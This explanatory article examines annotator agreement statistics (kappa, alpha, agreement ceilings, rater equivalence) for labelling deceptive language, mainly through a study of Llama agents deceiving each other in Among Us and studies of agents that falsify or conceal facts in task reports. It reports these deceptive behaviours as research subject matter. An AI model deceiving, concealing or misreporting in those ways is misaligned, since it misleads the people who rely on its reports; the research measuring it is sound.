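# Annotator agreement on deception categories: why a classifier can agree with people more than they agree with each other

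## What is compared when people and models label deceptive language?

Annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material separately choose the same labels. Researchers who study deceptive language depend on it because a transcript doesn't show which sentences were meant to mislead. They ask coders (also called annotators or raters) to sort statements into kinds of deception. Lately they give most of the sorting to a classifier, a program that chooses from the same set of labels. The classifier is now usually a large language model that follows written instructions, which some papers call a judge. The usual argument for trusting a classifier is that its labels match the coders'.

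Even one sentence can be hard to assign to a single category of deception. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had language models play Among Us against each other. In this game, most players (the crewmates) do chores around a map, a few hidden impostors try to kill them, and everyone meets now and then to argue about whom to throw out. Milkowski and Weninger give the line "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" as an example of equivocation, which they define as vague or non-committal wording that misleads while staying technically true. "Near" and "earlier" fix neither a place nor a time, and "didn't really see" leaves room for having seen something. But a second careful reader who knows that the speaker watched another player walk out of Storage could fairly call the line concealment, because it leaves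 out a relevant fact. And if the speaker did the killing, the second half of the sentence is untrue, which makes it falsification.

### Where the three categories come from

The three labels come from interpersonal deception theory, which the communication researchers David Buller and Judee Burgoon set out in 1996. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024), a review of feints and fakes, describes deception in this theory as a deliberate act by which a sender tries to change how a receiver interprets something. The sender can lie about the truth (falsification), hide it (concealment) or avoid the point (equivocation). All three require intent, so a penalty taker who loses balance and thereby sends the goalkeeper the wrong way has made what the theory calls an honest mistake.

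The two definitions of equivocation just given differ slightly, because dodging a question is not the same as answering it vaguely. A coder using the sports paper's definition would label a change of subject differently from a coder using the Among Us paper's.

Other researchers have categorized deception differently. *I Never Said That!* (Gilbert, 2012), a thesis on how people judge the deceptiveness of different messages, reviews earlier lists. Turner, Edgley and Olmstead (1975) had five types: lies, exaggerations, half-truths, secrets and diversionary responses. Metts (1989) had falsification, distortion and omission, plus "escape" for dishonest messages that fitted nowhere else. Burgoon, Buller and their co-workers derived their three types from five dimensions on which a message can vary: how true, complete, direct, clear and personal it is. Gilbert notes that they acknowledged the three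 types do not cover every possibility.

The main rival, McCornack's information manipulation theory of 1992, takes its four dimensions from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, matches the two schemes. Completeness corresponds to quantity, truthfulness to quality, relevance to relation and clarity to manner, and only the personal dimension has no counterpart. Under either theory, a sentence can be both incomplete and unclear, as the Storage line is. An instruction to pick one label forces a choice that the underlying theory does not require.

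There is some evidence that the three forms differ in practice. In *Interpersonal deception* (Buller, Burgoon and colleagues, 1994), interviewees answered two questions truthfully and then acted out one of the three forms. Participants rated equivocation as the most brief, vague and hesitant of the three, and falsification as the least. The experimenters had assigned the forms, so they knew which one each interviewee was supposed to produce, but a coder with a transcript has to infer the form from the words and has no assignment to check the answer against.

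### What a coder has to know

The information that coder needs depends on the category. Milkowski and Weninger define falsification as stating information known to be false. Their example is "I was in Medbay the whole time", said by an agent that had been in Electrical after a kill. The wording alone doesn't show that the statement is false, so the coder needs a record of where the agent was and some reason to think the agent knew it.

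Labeling concealment requires still more knowledge and judgment. In the example, a speaker says "I finished my tasks quickly" but leaves out that a kill took place nearby. The sentence alone reads as small talk, so to label it correctly a coder must know about the kill, believe that the speaker knew about it too, and judge it relevant enough for an honest player to mention.

Equivocation is the easiest category to identify from the text alone, because hedges and vague place names are visible. But an honest player who saw very little would also use them. Whether the vagueness misleads anyone still depends on the facts, and whether the speaker meant to mislead depends on the speaker's internal state, which is contested for language models.

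Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) regard intent as unobservable in text, so *DECOR*, their system for auditing deceptive answers by language models, does not try to judge it. The system breaks the background material given to a model into single facts and scores how the answer handles each fact on McCornack's four dimensions. In one case, the answer is a promotional text for a college with no elite partnerships and low enrolment. The text doesn't mention the lack of partnerships (quantity), shifts from enrolment to mentorship (relation) and describes the rest vaguely (manner). Because each dimension gets its own score, nobody has to decide whether the text is concealment or equivocation. However, the method requires a record of the background facts, which many transcripts lack.

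### Why a classifier, and how researchers check it

Milkowski and Weninger's 1,100 games produced 34,882 usable utterances in meetings. A coder who spent half a minute on each would need about 290 hours, and measuring agreement takes at least two coders. So they used Gemini, Google's language model, as the classifier. Beforehand, two people, Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT each labelled a random sample of 50 utterances, about one in every 700, and the researchers chose Gemini based on its agreement with the people.

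Researchers can make three kinds of comparison. Human–human agreement is how often two coders give the same item the same label, which gives some idea of how fully the definitions and available information determine the label. Model–human agreement is how often a classifier and a coder give the same label. Model–model agreement is how often two classifiers do, which helps show how much the results depend on the choice of classifier.

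To measure model–human agreement, researchers can score the classifier against each coder separately and average the results, or merge the coders' labels into one consensus label per item and score against that. They usually merge labels by majority vote. With only two coders, a vote cannot break a tie, so Cai and colleagues had their two experts discuss each disagreement until they agreed on a label. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe majority voting as common practice but argue against it for tasks where people can legitimately differ, recommending instead that the classifier be scored against one rater at a time. (Weninger co-wrote both this paper and the Among Us study.) The same classifier can get noticeably different scores under the two methods, so a model–human figure is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced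 it.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand, but some of the matches come free. Two coders who tossed coins to choose between two labels would match on about half the items without reading any of them. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that takes the free part out:

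κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, written as a fraction, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A labeller's share for a label is the fraction of items to which that labeller gives the label. Multiplying the two labellers' shares for each label and adding up the products gives p_e.

Suppose two coders sort 50 statements into concealment and equivocation, with the following (invented) result.

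| | Coder B: concealment | Coder B: equivocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: concealment | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Coder A: equivocation | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The coders match on 20 + 20 = 40 statements out of 50, so p_o is 0.80. Each coder uses each label half the time, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Chance alone would produce 25 matches, so the coders made 15 of the 25 possible matches beyond chance.

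A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In a sample this small, a single label can noticeably change kappa. If coder B changes one label to match coder A's, agreement rises from 80% to 82% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.64.

The chance term in the formula, p_e, is the agreement expected if coders assigned labels at random in the same proportions as the real coders. Kappa therefore depends on those proportions as well as on how well people read. With two equally used labels, p_e is one half and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. With three, p_e drops to one third and the same agreement gives 0.70. When nearly every item gets the same label, p_e approaches 1, and kappa can be near zero even when percent agreement is very high.

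Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the coders' observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all their labels were pooled and reassigned at random. It works for any number of coders and for data with missing labels, and researchers can weight some disagreements more heavily than others. For the table above, alpha is 0.604, almost the same as kappa. The two differ more when the coders use the labels in different proportions, because alpha pools those proportions and kappa keeps them separate.

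Researchers use conflicting conventions to judge whether agreement is high enough. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a scale for kappa on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect", though they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.80 but allows tentative conclusions down to 0.667. Agreement among the coders in the table is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale but too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Cai and colleagues' experts meet both standards, with kappas of 0.870 for the models' written-out thoughts and 0.836 for their answers, but they only had to decide whether a text was deceptive, which is probably easier than deciding in what way.

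### Reliability, validity and the human yardstick

Kappa, alpha and percent agreement between coders all measure reliability, which is how consistently a labelling procedure gives the same result. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to measure. For example, two coders who read "I was in Medbay the whole time" without the game log might both mark it as honest because it is plain and specific. They would agree perfectly, but both would be wrong if the log showed that the speaker was in Electrical. The log is the ground truth, a record of the facts that does not depend on the coders' opinion.

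A classifier's agreement with human labels can also differ from its accuracy. Researchers often cite a kappa or alpha above the customary threshold to justify treating human labels as a stand-in for the truth, and Resnick and colleagues show with a small calculation why this is risky. In terms of 100 statements, each either deceptive or honest, suppose the human labels are right about 90. A classifier that is right about all 100 will agree with the human labels on 90. A second classifier that repeats all 10 human mistakes and makes 10 more on statements the humans got right will also agree with the human labels on 90, but it will be right about only 80. Because the two classifiers have the same agreement score, choosing between them requires knowing whether each tends to err on the same items as people do.

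When no ground truth is available, researchers tend to use agreement between people as the standard for judging a classifier. Milkowski and Weninger did this when they sorted the same utterances by speech act (requests, assertions, promises and so on). They adopted Gemini because it matched people as closely as people matched each other. Using human agreement as the standard can easily lead to treating it as a ceiling, on the assumption that a program standing in for people should not be able to agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

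Classifiers can agree with people more than people agree with each other. In the Among Us study, the two people agreed with each other on 73% of the deception labels, while Gemini agreed with people on 86%. Resnick and colleagues compare classifiers with people using rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined labels score as well as the classifier. In their example curve, the classifier has a rater equivalence of 1.96, so it scores better than one person and almost as well as two.

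## What did the Among Us study find when it compared two people and two models?

Milkowski and Weninger studied how language models talk when some of them have a reason to mislead the rest. Every player in their 1,100 games ran on Meta's Llama 3.2, and the meetings produced more than a million tokens of dialogue (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers classified deception as falsification, concealment or equivocation, and used a fourth label, "missing / uninterpretable", for output that was empty, cut off or too garbled to classify.

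They ran the 50-utterance check on this scheme and on the one for speech acts, with these results:

| | Speech acts | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini–human | 72% | 86% |
| Gemini–ChatGPT | 62% | 64% |

The two people agreed with each other about equally often under both schemes, and so did the two models. Only Gemini–human agreement changed much, by 14 points.

The researchers made a stronger claim about Gemini's labelling of deception than of speech acts, writing that it "aligned most closely with human interpretations of deceptive language". They then used Gemini to label the full set of utterances.

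### The finding that rests on Gemini's labels

Milkowski and Weninger report that 91.2% of deceptive utterances were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment. The other 6.0% were missing or unclassified. Equivocation was slightly more common in winning games (93.4%) than in losing ones (90.5%), but the mix of deception types did not differ reliably. The frequency of equivocation rose with the number of players voted out of a game, with a correlation of 0.56.

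The Among Us study attributes the pattern to how developers train language models. Training that rewards plausible, helpful and safe answers penalizes open falsehoods, but it does little to discourage hedging and omission, and may even encourage them. On this account, the agents become vague when they come under suspicion. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the study's result as evidence that impostors rely on equivocation rather than outright lies.

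All of these percentages are based on Gemini's labels. Milkowski and Weninger write in their limitations that Gemini's categories, though internally consistent, "may not capture the full nuance of communicative intent". That wording is fairly mild, because if Gemini tends to label false alibis as equivocation, the 2.2% is too low and the gap between vagueness and lying is smaller than it appears.

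### The highest agreement that two coders allow

A classifier can agree with two people 86% of the time on average, even if they agree with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose two coders label 100 utterances and agree on 73. On each of those 73, the classifier matches either both coders or neither. On the other 27, the coders gave different labels, so the classifier can match at most one of them. The maximum number of matches is therefore 2 × 73 + 27 = 173 out of 200, or 86.5%.

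In general, if two coders agree on a share p of the items, the classifier's average agreement with them cannot exceed

(2p + (1 − p)) / 2 = (1 + p) / 2

The formula assumes only that the coders and the classifier each give one label per item. It holds for any number of categories and for any classifier, including one that has read the game log and is never wrong. If two coders agree on 60% of items, the classifier's average agreement with them can be at most 80%, and if they agree on 90%, it can be at most 95%. This ceiling is higher than the coders' agreement with each other unless they agree on everything.

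If Gemini's 86% is an average over the two coders, it is almost the highest average possible given how often they disagreed. To reach it, Gemini must have given the coders' shared label on more than 99% of the utterances where they agreed, and matched one of them on at least 96% of those where they split. In a sample of 50, Gemini reached the maximum of exactly 86% if the coders agreed on 36 utterances, or fell one match short of the maximum of 87% if they agreed on 37.

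On speech acts, human–human agreement of 72% puts the ceiling at 86%, and Gemini's 72% falls 14 points short. People found the two schemes equally hard to agree on, yet Gemini reached the ceiling only on deception categories. Milkowski and Weninger don't discuss the difference. It could mean that Gemini is very good at classifying deceptive language, since a good classifier will tend to agree with whichever coder is right. But a program that labeled every utterance equivocation could score just as well if the coders used that label often enough.

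### What else the 86% could mean

The paper gives one figure per scheme for agreement between Gemini and the human coders, but does not explain how it calculated that figure from two coders' labels. Several methods are possible, and they lead to quite different conclusions about how closely Gemini agreed with each coder.

| What the 86% would count | Highest possible value | Gemini's average agreement with the two coders |
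|---|---|---|
| Average of Gemini's agreement with each coder | 86.5% | 86% |
| Utterances on which Gemini matched at least one coder | 100% | 72.5% to 79.5% |
| Matches with a label the coders settled on together for each utterance | 100% | 72.5% to 86.5% |
| Matches with the coders' shared label, leaving out utterances they split on | 100% | 63% to 76% |

The ranges follow from the same counting as before. Take the second row. Out of 100 utterances, Gemini would match at least one coder on 86. At one extreme, those 86 include all 27 utterances that the coders split on, each worth half a match on average, plus 59 that they agreed on, which makes 13.5 + 59 = 72.5. At the other extreme they include all 73 agreed utterances and 13 split ones, which makes 73 + 6.5 = 79.5. (The third row assumes that the coders always settled on a label that one of them had already given.)

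If Milkowski and Weninger counted a match with either coder, Gemini was at best a little closer to each person than the two people were to each other, which makes its 86% agreement much less surprising. The same is true if they compared only the utterances on which the coders agreed. Gemini cannot have matched both coders at once on 86% of utterances, because the coders matched each other on only 73%.

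The average is probably the right reading. In the speech-act section, Milkowski and Weninger compare Gemini's 72% agreement with people to the 72% agreement between people, and conclude that Gemini matched people as closely as people matched each other. That conclusion only makes sense if both numbers measure agreement between one labeller and another. This is an inference from their wording, since the paper doesn't state it explicitly.

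The 73% agreement between the two people on deception doesn't match any whole number of matches out of 50 utterances, since 36 would be 72% and 37 would be 74%. The other two deception figures do fit, at 43 and 32 matches, as do all three speech-act figures. The researchers may have dropped a few utterances. With 44, for example, 32, 38 and 28 matches would round to 73%, 86% and 64%, and Gemini's average would be exactly at the ceiling. Partial credit for some labels or an error in the write-up would also explain the discrepancy. It is small, but it makes the number of items behind the 73% uncertain.

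Even with all 50 utterances, the sampling error is large. A 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 59% to 83%, so the same two people could easily have agreed noticeably more or less on another random sample.

### What the paper leaves out

Milkowski and Weninger report no chance-corrected agreement between the coders, or between Gemini and the coders. The one kappa they give for the deception labels, 0.83, compares repeated runs of Gemini with each other. Readers can't calculate the missing kappas without knowing how often each coder used each label, and the possible values vary widely. If both coders used the four labels equally often, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.64, which is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. If both labeled 80% of utterances as equivocation and spread the rest evenly over the other three labels, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of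 0.22, which is "fair" on that scale.

A confusion table, like the one for the 50 invented statements, would have supplied those shares and, unlike the percentages alone, shown which labels people mixed up. The paper concludes that agents are vague and don't lie, so confusing equivocation with concealment would matter less to that conclusion than confusing it with falsification.

At least one of the two human coders must have used equivocation less often than Gemini did in the full set, where Gemini's rate was 91%. If both coders had given that label to 91% of the 50-utterance sample, they would have agreed on at least 82% of it, but they agreed on only 73%. The study does not report whether Gemini also used the label less often in the sample than in the full set.

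The rare categories are a further difficulty. At Gemini's overall rates, a random sample of 50 would contain about 46 cases of equivocation, three uninterpretable utterances, one falsification and probably no concealment. Agreement on such a sample is very little evidence of whether Gemini recognizes a lie. A sample with, say, 30 utterances from each category would have been much more useful, although the researchers would then have needed to reweight the results to estimate agreement over the whole set.

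The agreement between ChatGPT and the coders is also missing, though it is needed to choose between the two models and to check the claim that Gemini "aligned most closely" with people. The claim may well be true, since the other figures imply a lower score for ChatGPT if the 86% is an average.

### What did the coders see?

The account of the coding leaves it unclear whether the two people read each utterance alone, with the surrounding conversation, or with a record of where the players had been, and whether Gemini and ChatGPT had the same material. A reader can spot hedging from the wording alone but not a false alibi, so labelling without context would push both people and models towards choosing equivocation.

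In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a text version of the game and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score each player's output in context from 1 to 10. It gave separate scores for lying (deliberately saying something false) and deception (any statement or action, true or false, meant to mislead for advantage). They found the scores poorly calibrated, with very few between 3 and 7, but judged from manual inspection that they were correct as yes-or-no labels.

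Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, go further. They test agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox, and they use the same three categories as Milkowski and Weninger but attach a requirement for evidence to each:

- Falsification needs an explicit claim that the record of the agent's actions contradicts.
- Equivocation needs evasive or downplaying wording about a problem that the agent had already observed.
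- Concealment needs a material fact that the agent already knew and left out of a report that implied completeness or should have included it.

The judge, again a Gemini model, must cite its evidence, and it can use the result of an action as evidence of what the agent knew only from the next turn on. Under these rules, vague wording alone does not count as equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger's definition also depends on the facts, but they do not describe how a coder was supposed to establish the facts.

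### Was there a label for honest speech?

The published list of categories has no entry for an utterance that isn't deceptive. Milkowski and Weninger refer readers to an online appendix for the exact prompts, which would show whether Gemini could give that answer. The main text is ambiguous. It describes the percentages as shares of "deceptive utterances", which suggests that the honest ones had already been removed. But the four shares add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, and they include missing output, which would be odd to count as deceptive. The paper also finds that equivocation dominates for crewmates as well as impostors, although crewmates have no hidden role to protect.

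If Gemini had to choose from the four listed labels, a crewmate's honest but tentative remark, such as "I think Red was near the reactor, but I'm not sure", would count as equivocation. The 91.2% would then mostly measure how vaguely the agents spoke. The link between equivocation and ejections would also be less informative, because games with more ejections tend to have more meetings and more talk, and a label that covers nine in ten utterances will appear more often as talk increases.

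Studies that let an utterance go unlabelled have produced very different distributions. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, whose judge could give a low score, found that crewmates almost never lied in their version of the game. Zhang and colleagues count non-deceptive and uncertain outcomes separately, and found that falsification was the most common type of deception for most of the nine models they tested.

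The result that contrasts most sharply with Milkowski and Weninger's also comes from Among Us. Ahn and colleagues had agents play the game inside Minecraft and used a language model to label impostors' deceptive acts from a list of 23. Across 192 games, it labeled 4,124 cases of spoken deception as falsification, 306 as concealment and 62 as equivocation. Falsification therefore made up about 92% and equivocation 1%, almost the reverse of Milkowski and Weninger's result. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Ahn and colleagues count hedged speech as concealment, but counting all concealment as equivocation would only raise equivocation to about 8%.

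The two studies differ in too many other ways for one to refute the other. The Minecraft players ran on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B instead of Llama 3.2, and half of the impostor set-ups included worked examples of deceptive tactics, which may have encouraged lying. Ahn and colleagues also report the more usual pattern of agreement, with a human–human kappa of 0.792 and a lower human–model score of 0.709, though they call the second number a kappa in one place and a rank correlation in another.

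## Why can a good classifier agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Using simulations, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) found in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a classifier can beat human–human agreement, especially when the coders are noisy. Many researchers have treated that agreement as the highest score a classifier can reach. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, and in three of its datasets the classifiers had come close to that level.

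The basic reason is that when two coders are compared, a mistake by either one can cause a disagreement. If a very good classifier replaces one of them, only the other coder's mistakes remain.

### Coders who make independent mistakes

Suppose that every statement has one correct label out of two, and that each coder is right on a share a of the statements. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one coder got a statement wrong doesn't help predict whether the other did. Two coders then agree when both are right, which happens on a × a of the statements, and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong label to choose:

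human–human agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

A classifier that is always right agrees with a coder whenever the coder is right. If two coders choose between two labels, are each right on 90% of statements, and make errors independently, the classifier agrees with each of them on 90% of statements. The coders agree with each other on only 82%, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.

We can also use the same formula to estimate coders' accuracy from how often they agree. In the Among Us study, coders agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each coder is right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A perfect classifier would agree with each coder on about 84% of statements, 11 points more than the coders agree with each other.

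Real classifiers also make mistakes. If a classifier is right on a share m of the statements, and its mistakes are independent of the coders' too, then

model–human agreement = ma + (1 − m)(1 − a)

Subtracting human–human agreement leaves a(m − a) − (1 − a)(m − a), which simplifies to

model–human agreement − human–human agreement = (m − a)(2a − 1)

The factor 2a − 1 is positive as long as the coders do better than a coin toss. So under these assumptions, a classifier agrees with people more than they agree with each other exactly when it is more accurate than they are. The figures below are for coders who are right 84% of the time.

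| Classifier's accuracy | Model–human agreement | Difference from human–human agreement (73%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | −10 points |
| 80% | 70% | −3 points |
| 84% | 73% | 0 |
| 90% | 77% | +4 points |
| 100% | 84% | +11 points |

(The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.) A classifier that is about as accurate as the coders will agree with them about as much as they agree with each other. If classifiers improve to that level and then stall, human–human agreement will look like an upper limit, even though a better classifier could exceed it.

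Gemini's 86% in the Among Us study, if it is an average over the two coders, is higher than anything in the table. This is not a serious problem for the model behind the table, because in a sample of 50 the difference between 84% and 86% is one utterance. Allowing for four labels also closes part of the gap, because two coders who are both wrong will often choose different wrong labels. If mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong labels, 73% agreement implies that each coder is right 85% of the time. But a classifier with 90% accuracy would still be expected to agree with each coder only about 77% of the time, so on this explanation Gemini was either close to perfect or lucky in the sample.

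The conclusion that the classifier must be more accurate than the coders depends on the coders being equally accurate. Suppose there are two labels, and one coder is always right while the other is right 73% of the time. They agree on 73% of statements, and their average accuracy is 86.5%. A classifier that is right 82% of the time would agree with them slightly more than 73% of the time on average. It would therefore agree with the coders more than they agree with each other, despite being less accurate than they are on average. This happens because the weaker coder's mistakes affect every human–human comparison but only half of the model–human ones. Few pairs of coders are that uneven, but with only two coders and no ground truth, researchers can't tell how uneven their pair was.

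### When no label is correct

The calculation so far assumes that every statement has a correct label, which may not be true for categories like equivocation and concealment. Two careful coders could reasonably label the statement about being near Storage differently, even if both had the game log.

A classifier can agree with people more than they agree with each other by giving each statement its most popular label. Suppose a study draws its coders at random from a large pool of trained coders, who may disagree about any statement. Whatever label the first coder gives, the chance that the second coder gives the same one is that label's share of the pool. That share can't be larger than the most popular label's share, which is the chance that a random coder agrees with the classifier. So the classifier agrees with a random coder at least as often as two random coders agree with each other.

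Suppose there are three statements, on which the pool would split 90/10, 70/30 and 60/40.

| How the pool splits | Agreement between two random coders | Agreement between the most popular label and a random coder |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 90% |
| 70/30 | 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% | 70% |
| 60/40 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% | 60% |
| Average | 64% | 73% |

The 73% here measures agreement between the model and humans, and it is similar to the Among Us study's human–human figure only by coincidence. The two columns are equal only if the coders are unanimous or divide evenly among the labels they use. With two labels, the gap is widest when the coders split 75/25. Choosing the more common label then matches a coder 75% of the time, while two coders match each other 62.5% of the time.

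The classifier can sometimes miss the popular label and still agree with coders more than they agree with each other. If it chose the minority label on the 60/40 statement, it would still average 67% agreement, against 64% for two coders. The popular label is easiest to miss when coders are closely split, which is also when missing it lowers the classifier's average agreement least.

A classifier can agree with people more than they agree with each other without being more perceptive than they are. Individual coders have habits, such as calling any omission concealment, and their attention sometimes lapses. A classifier that has learned how most people use the words may deviate less from the typical reading of a statement. It would then match a typical coder better than another coder would, even if that reading were wrong.

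### Scores and averages of several coders

When coders rate statements on a scale instead of sorting them into categories, researchers often measure agreement with a correlation. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how random error weakens correlations. If each score is a true value plus random error, and the errors of different scorers are independent, then

highest possible model–human correlation = √(reliability of the classifier × reliability of the coder)

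A coder's reliability here is the correlation between the scores of two equally good coders. A classifier's reliability is 1 if its scores contain no random error. If two coders correlate at 0.50, a classifier can therefore correlate with each of them at up to √0.50 ≈ 0.71. The "true value" in this formula is what the coders' scores have in common, so it includes any bias they all share.

Averaging several coders cancels some of their random error, which raises the limit further. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k equally good coders, where r is the reliability of one:

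reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.50, the formulas give these values.

| Coders in the average | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation a classifier can have with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) illustrates how much an automatic judge's agreement with people depends on which human labels it is compared with. Four people and the judge scored 168 images against a rubric, and the researchers measured agreement using a form of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Pairs of people averaged 0.531. The judge scored between 0.532 and 0.581 against each person separately, slightly above the average pair, and 0.729 against the majority label of all four.

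Most of the apparent jump from 0.53 to 0.73 therefore comes from changing the reference. But the judge also did well in a fairer comparison. Each person's scores correlated with the average of the other three at between 0.587 and 0.657, while the judge's correlated with the average of all four at 0.698. If 0.531 is roughly the reliability of one person, the formulas predict 0.64 for a person compared with three others and 0.66 for an equally good person compared with four. The extra person in the average therefore explains only about 0.02 of the judge's lead. The researchers concluded that replacing the judge with a fifth human wouldn't make the measurement more reliable, which seems right for this sample. But they had picked equal numbers of images at each of the judge's scores, and kappa would probably be different on a random sample.

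Categorical labels have a similar problem. Resnick and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels every item "positive" when 60% of people would agree with that label on each item. It matches a random person on 60% of items. It would match the majority vote of three people on 65%, and its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, though the classifier and the people's opinions haven't changed. They warn that it is misleading to compare a classifier's correlation with a majority vote to one person's correlation with another.

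Some published comparisons mix the two in this way. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details of how natural language processing (NLP) researchers describe their human annotation. Their best model reached an alpha of 0.606 against labels that people had settled through discussion and adjudication. They call this comparable to the human–human alpha of 0.585, but that figure compares individuals, whose labels contain mistakes that the adjudication was meant to remove, so the comparison somewhat favors the model. They also compared the model with the individual annotations made before adjudication and report that this supports the same conclusion.

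### A bound on how accurate the coders are

Researchers may be able to show that a classifier is more accurate than the average coder even without knowing the true labels. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) do this in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* by combining an upper bound on the coders' accuracy with a lower bound on the classifier's.

Two coders who are both right about an item must agree on it. If each is right on a share a of the items, and one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, then both are right on at least a² of the items, so human–human agreement is at least a². The upper bound on a is therefore the square root of human–human agreement, which is 85.4% when agreement is 73%.

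With only a few coders, this simple square root is an approximation. In the extreme case above, where one coder was always right and the other was right 73% of the time, their average accuracy was 86.5%, which is already over the limit. Xu and colleagues' strict bound also includes each coder's agreement with himself or herself, which is always 100%:

average coder accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all pairs, including each coder paired with himself or herself)

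For two coders who agree on 73% of items, this gives √((1 + 1 + 0.73 + 0.73) / 4) = 93%. The strict and approximate bounds get closer as the number of coders grows.

The classifier's agreement with the human reference label, usually a majority vote, is the lower bound on its accuracy. This bound holds if, on the items where the reference is wrong, the classifier is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. A classifier that tends to repeat the humans' mistakes violates this assumption.

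If the classifier's lower bound is above the coders' upper bound, the classifier is more accurate than the average coder. Xu and colleagues also calculate a confidence score, which depends on the size of the gap and the number of items.

Xu and colleagues checked the assumptions on two tasks with known answers. Ten crowd workers looked at 100 images per task and picked either the most common color or the most common shape. They were right 84% of the time on color and 54% on shape. A worker was slightly more likely to be right when another worker was, as the upper bound requires. The lower bound's assumption also held, but by a smaller margin for the weaker shape classifier, which was right on 58% of the images where the human label was wrong. Counting objects has much clearer right answers than judging deception. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to test the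 assumptions wherever possible.

They then applied the method to published language classifiers.

| Task | Approximate bound on coders | Strict bound on coders | Best classifier's agreement with the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Five levels of sentiment | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |

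The sentence-pair classifier passed both bounds, with a confidence score above 99.9% on 10,000 items. The positive-or-negative classifier also passed both, but its confidence score was only 62% on 1,821 items. Both scores use the approximate bound. The result for five-level sentiment was inconclusive, because a classifier that falls below the bound could still be better than the coders.

The Among Us study's figures are compatible with Gemini being more accurate than the coders, but they are too weak for this test to establish it. Gemini's 86% is just above the approximate bound of 85.4% and well below the strict bound of 93%. With 50 utterances, Xu and colleagues' confidence score would be negative even for the approximate bound.

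### How many coders is a classifier worth?

Resnick and colleagues use a measure called rater equivalence to express a classifier's performance as a number of people. They score the classifier and people against the same reference. The measure requires a dataset in which several coders have labelled each item. The researchers set aside one coder's label on each item and use the remaining labels to form panels of one, two, three or more people. They combine each panel's labels into a prediction of the label they set aside, score the prediction, and average the scores over up to 200 ways of dividing the labels. They then plot the average score against panel size and call the result a power curve.

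The classifier is scored against the same set-aside labels. Its rater equivalence is the panel size at which the power curve reaches the classifier's score. A fractional value means the panel has one more person on some items, so 2.5 means three people on half of the items and two on the rest.

A poor way of combining a panel's labels weakens the panel and can make the classifier look much better by comparison. Simple vote-counting can predict badly, because it turns a single "yes" into certainty that the next person will also say yes. Resnick and colleagues instead base their predictions on other items with the same pattern of labels. If two positives and a negative were followed by another positive on 90% of those items, they predict a positive with 90% probability. They prefer to score predictions with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability on the label that the set-aside coder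 gave and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In one of their datasets, where Reddit votes predicted which of two images people would prefer, the votes were worth 2.39 people under the better combining method and 11.41 under simple vote-counting.

Their largest case study used a classifier of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Between 10 and 20 people had labelled each comment, and Resnick and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 2,000 comments. The classifier was worth 4.24 people before they adjusted its probabilities to match how often people labelled comments as attacks, and 7.63 people afterward. The power curve is almost flat there, so the confidence intervals are wide, but the classifier clearly predicted a random person's label better than one other person did. The classifier's developers had tested it on a different sample against the majority vote of ten people, and found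 that it did better than groups of three and worse than groups of five.

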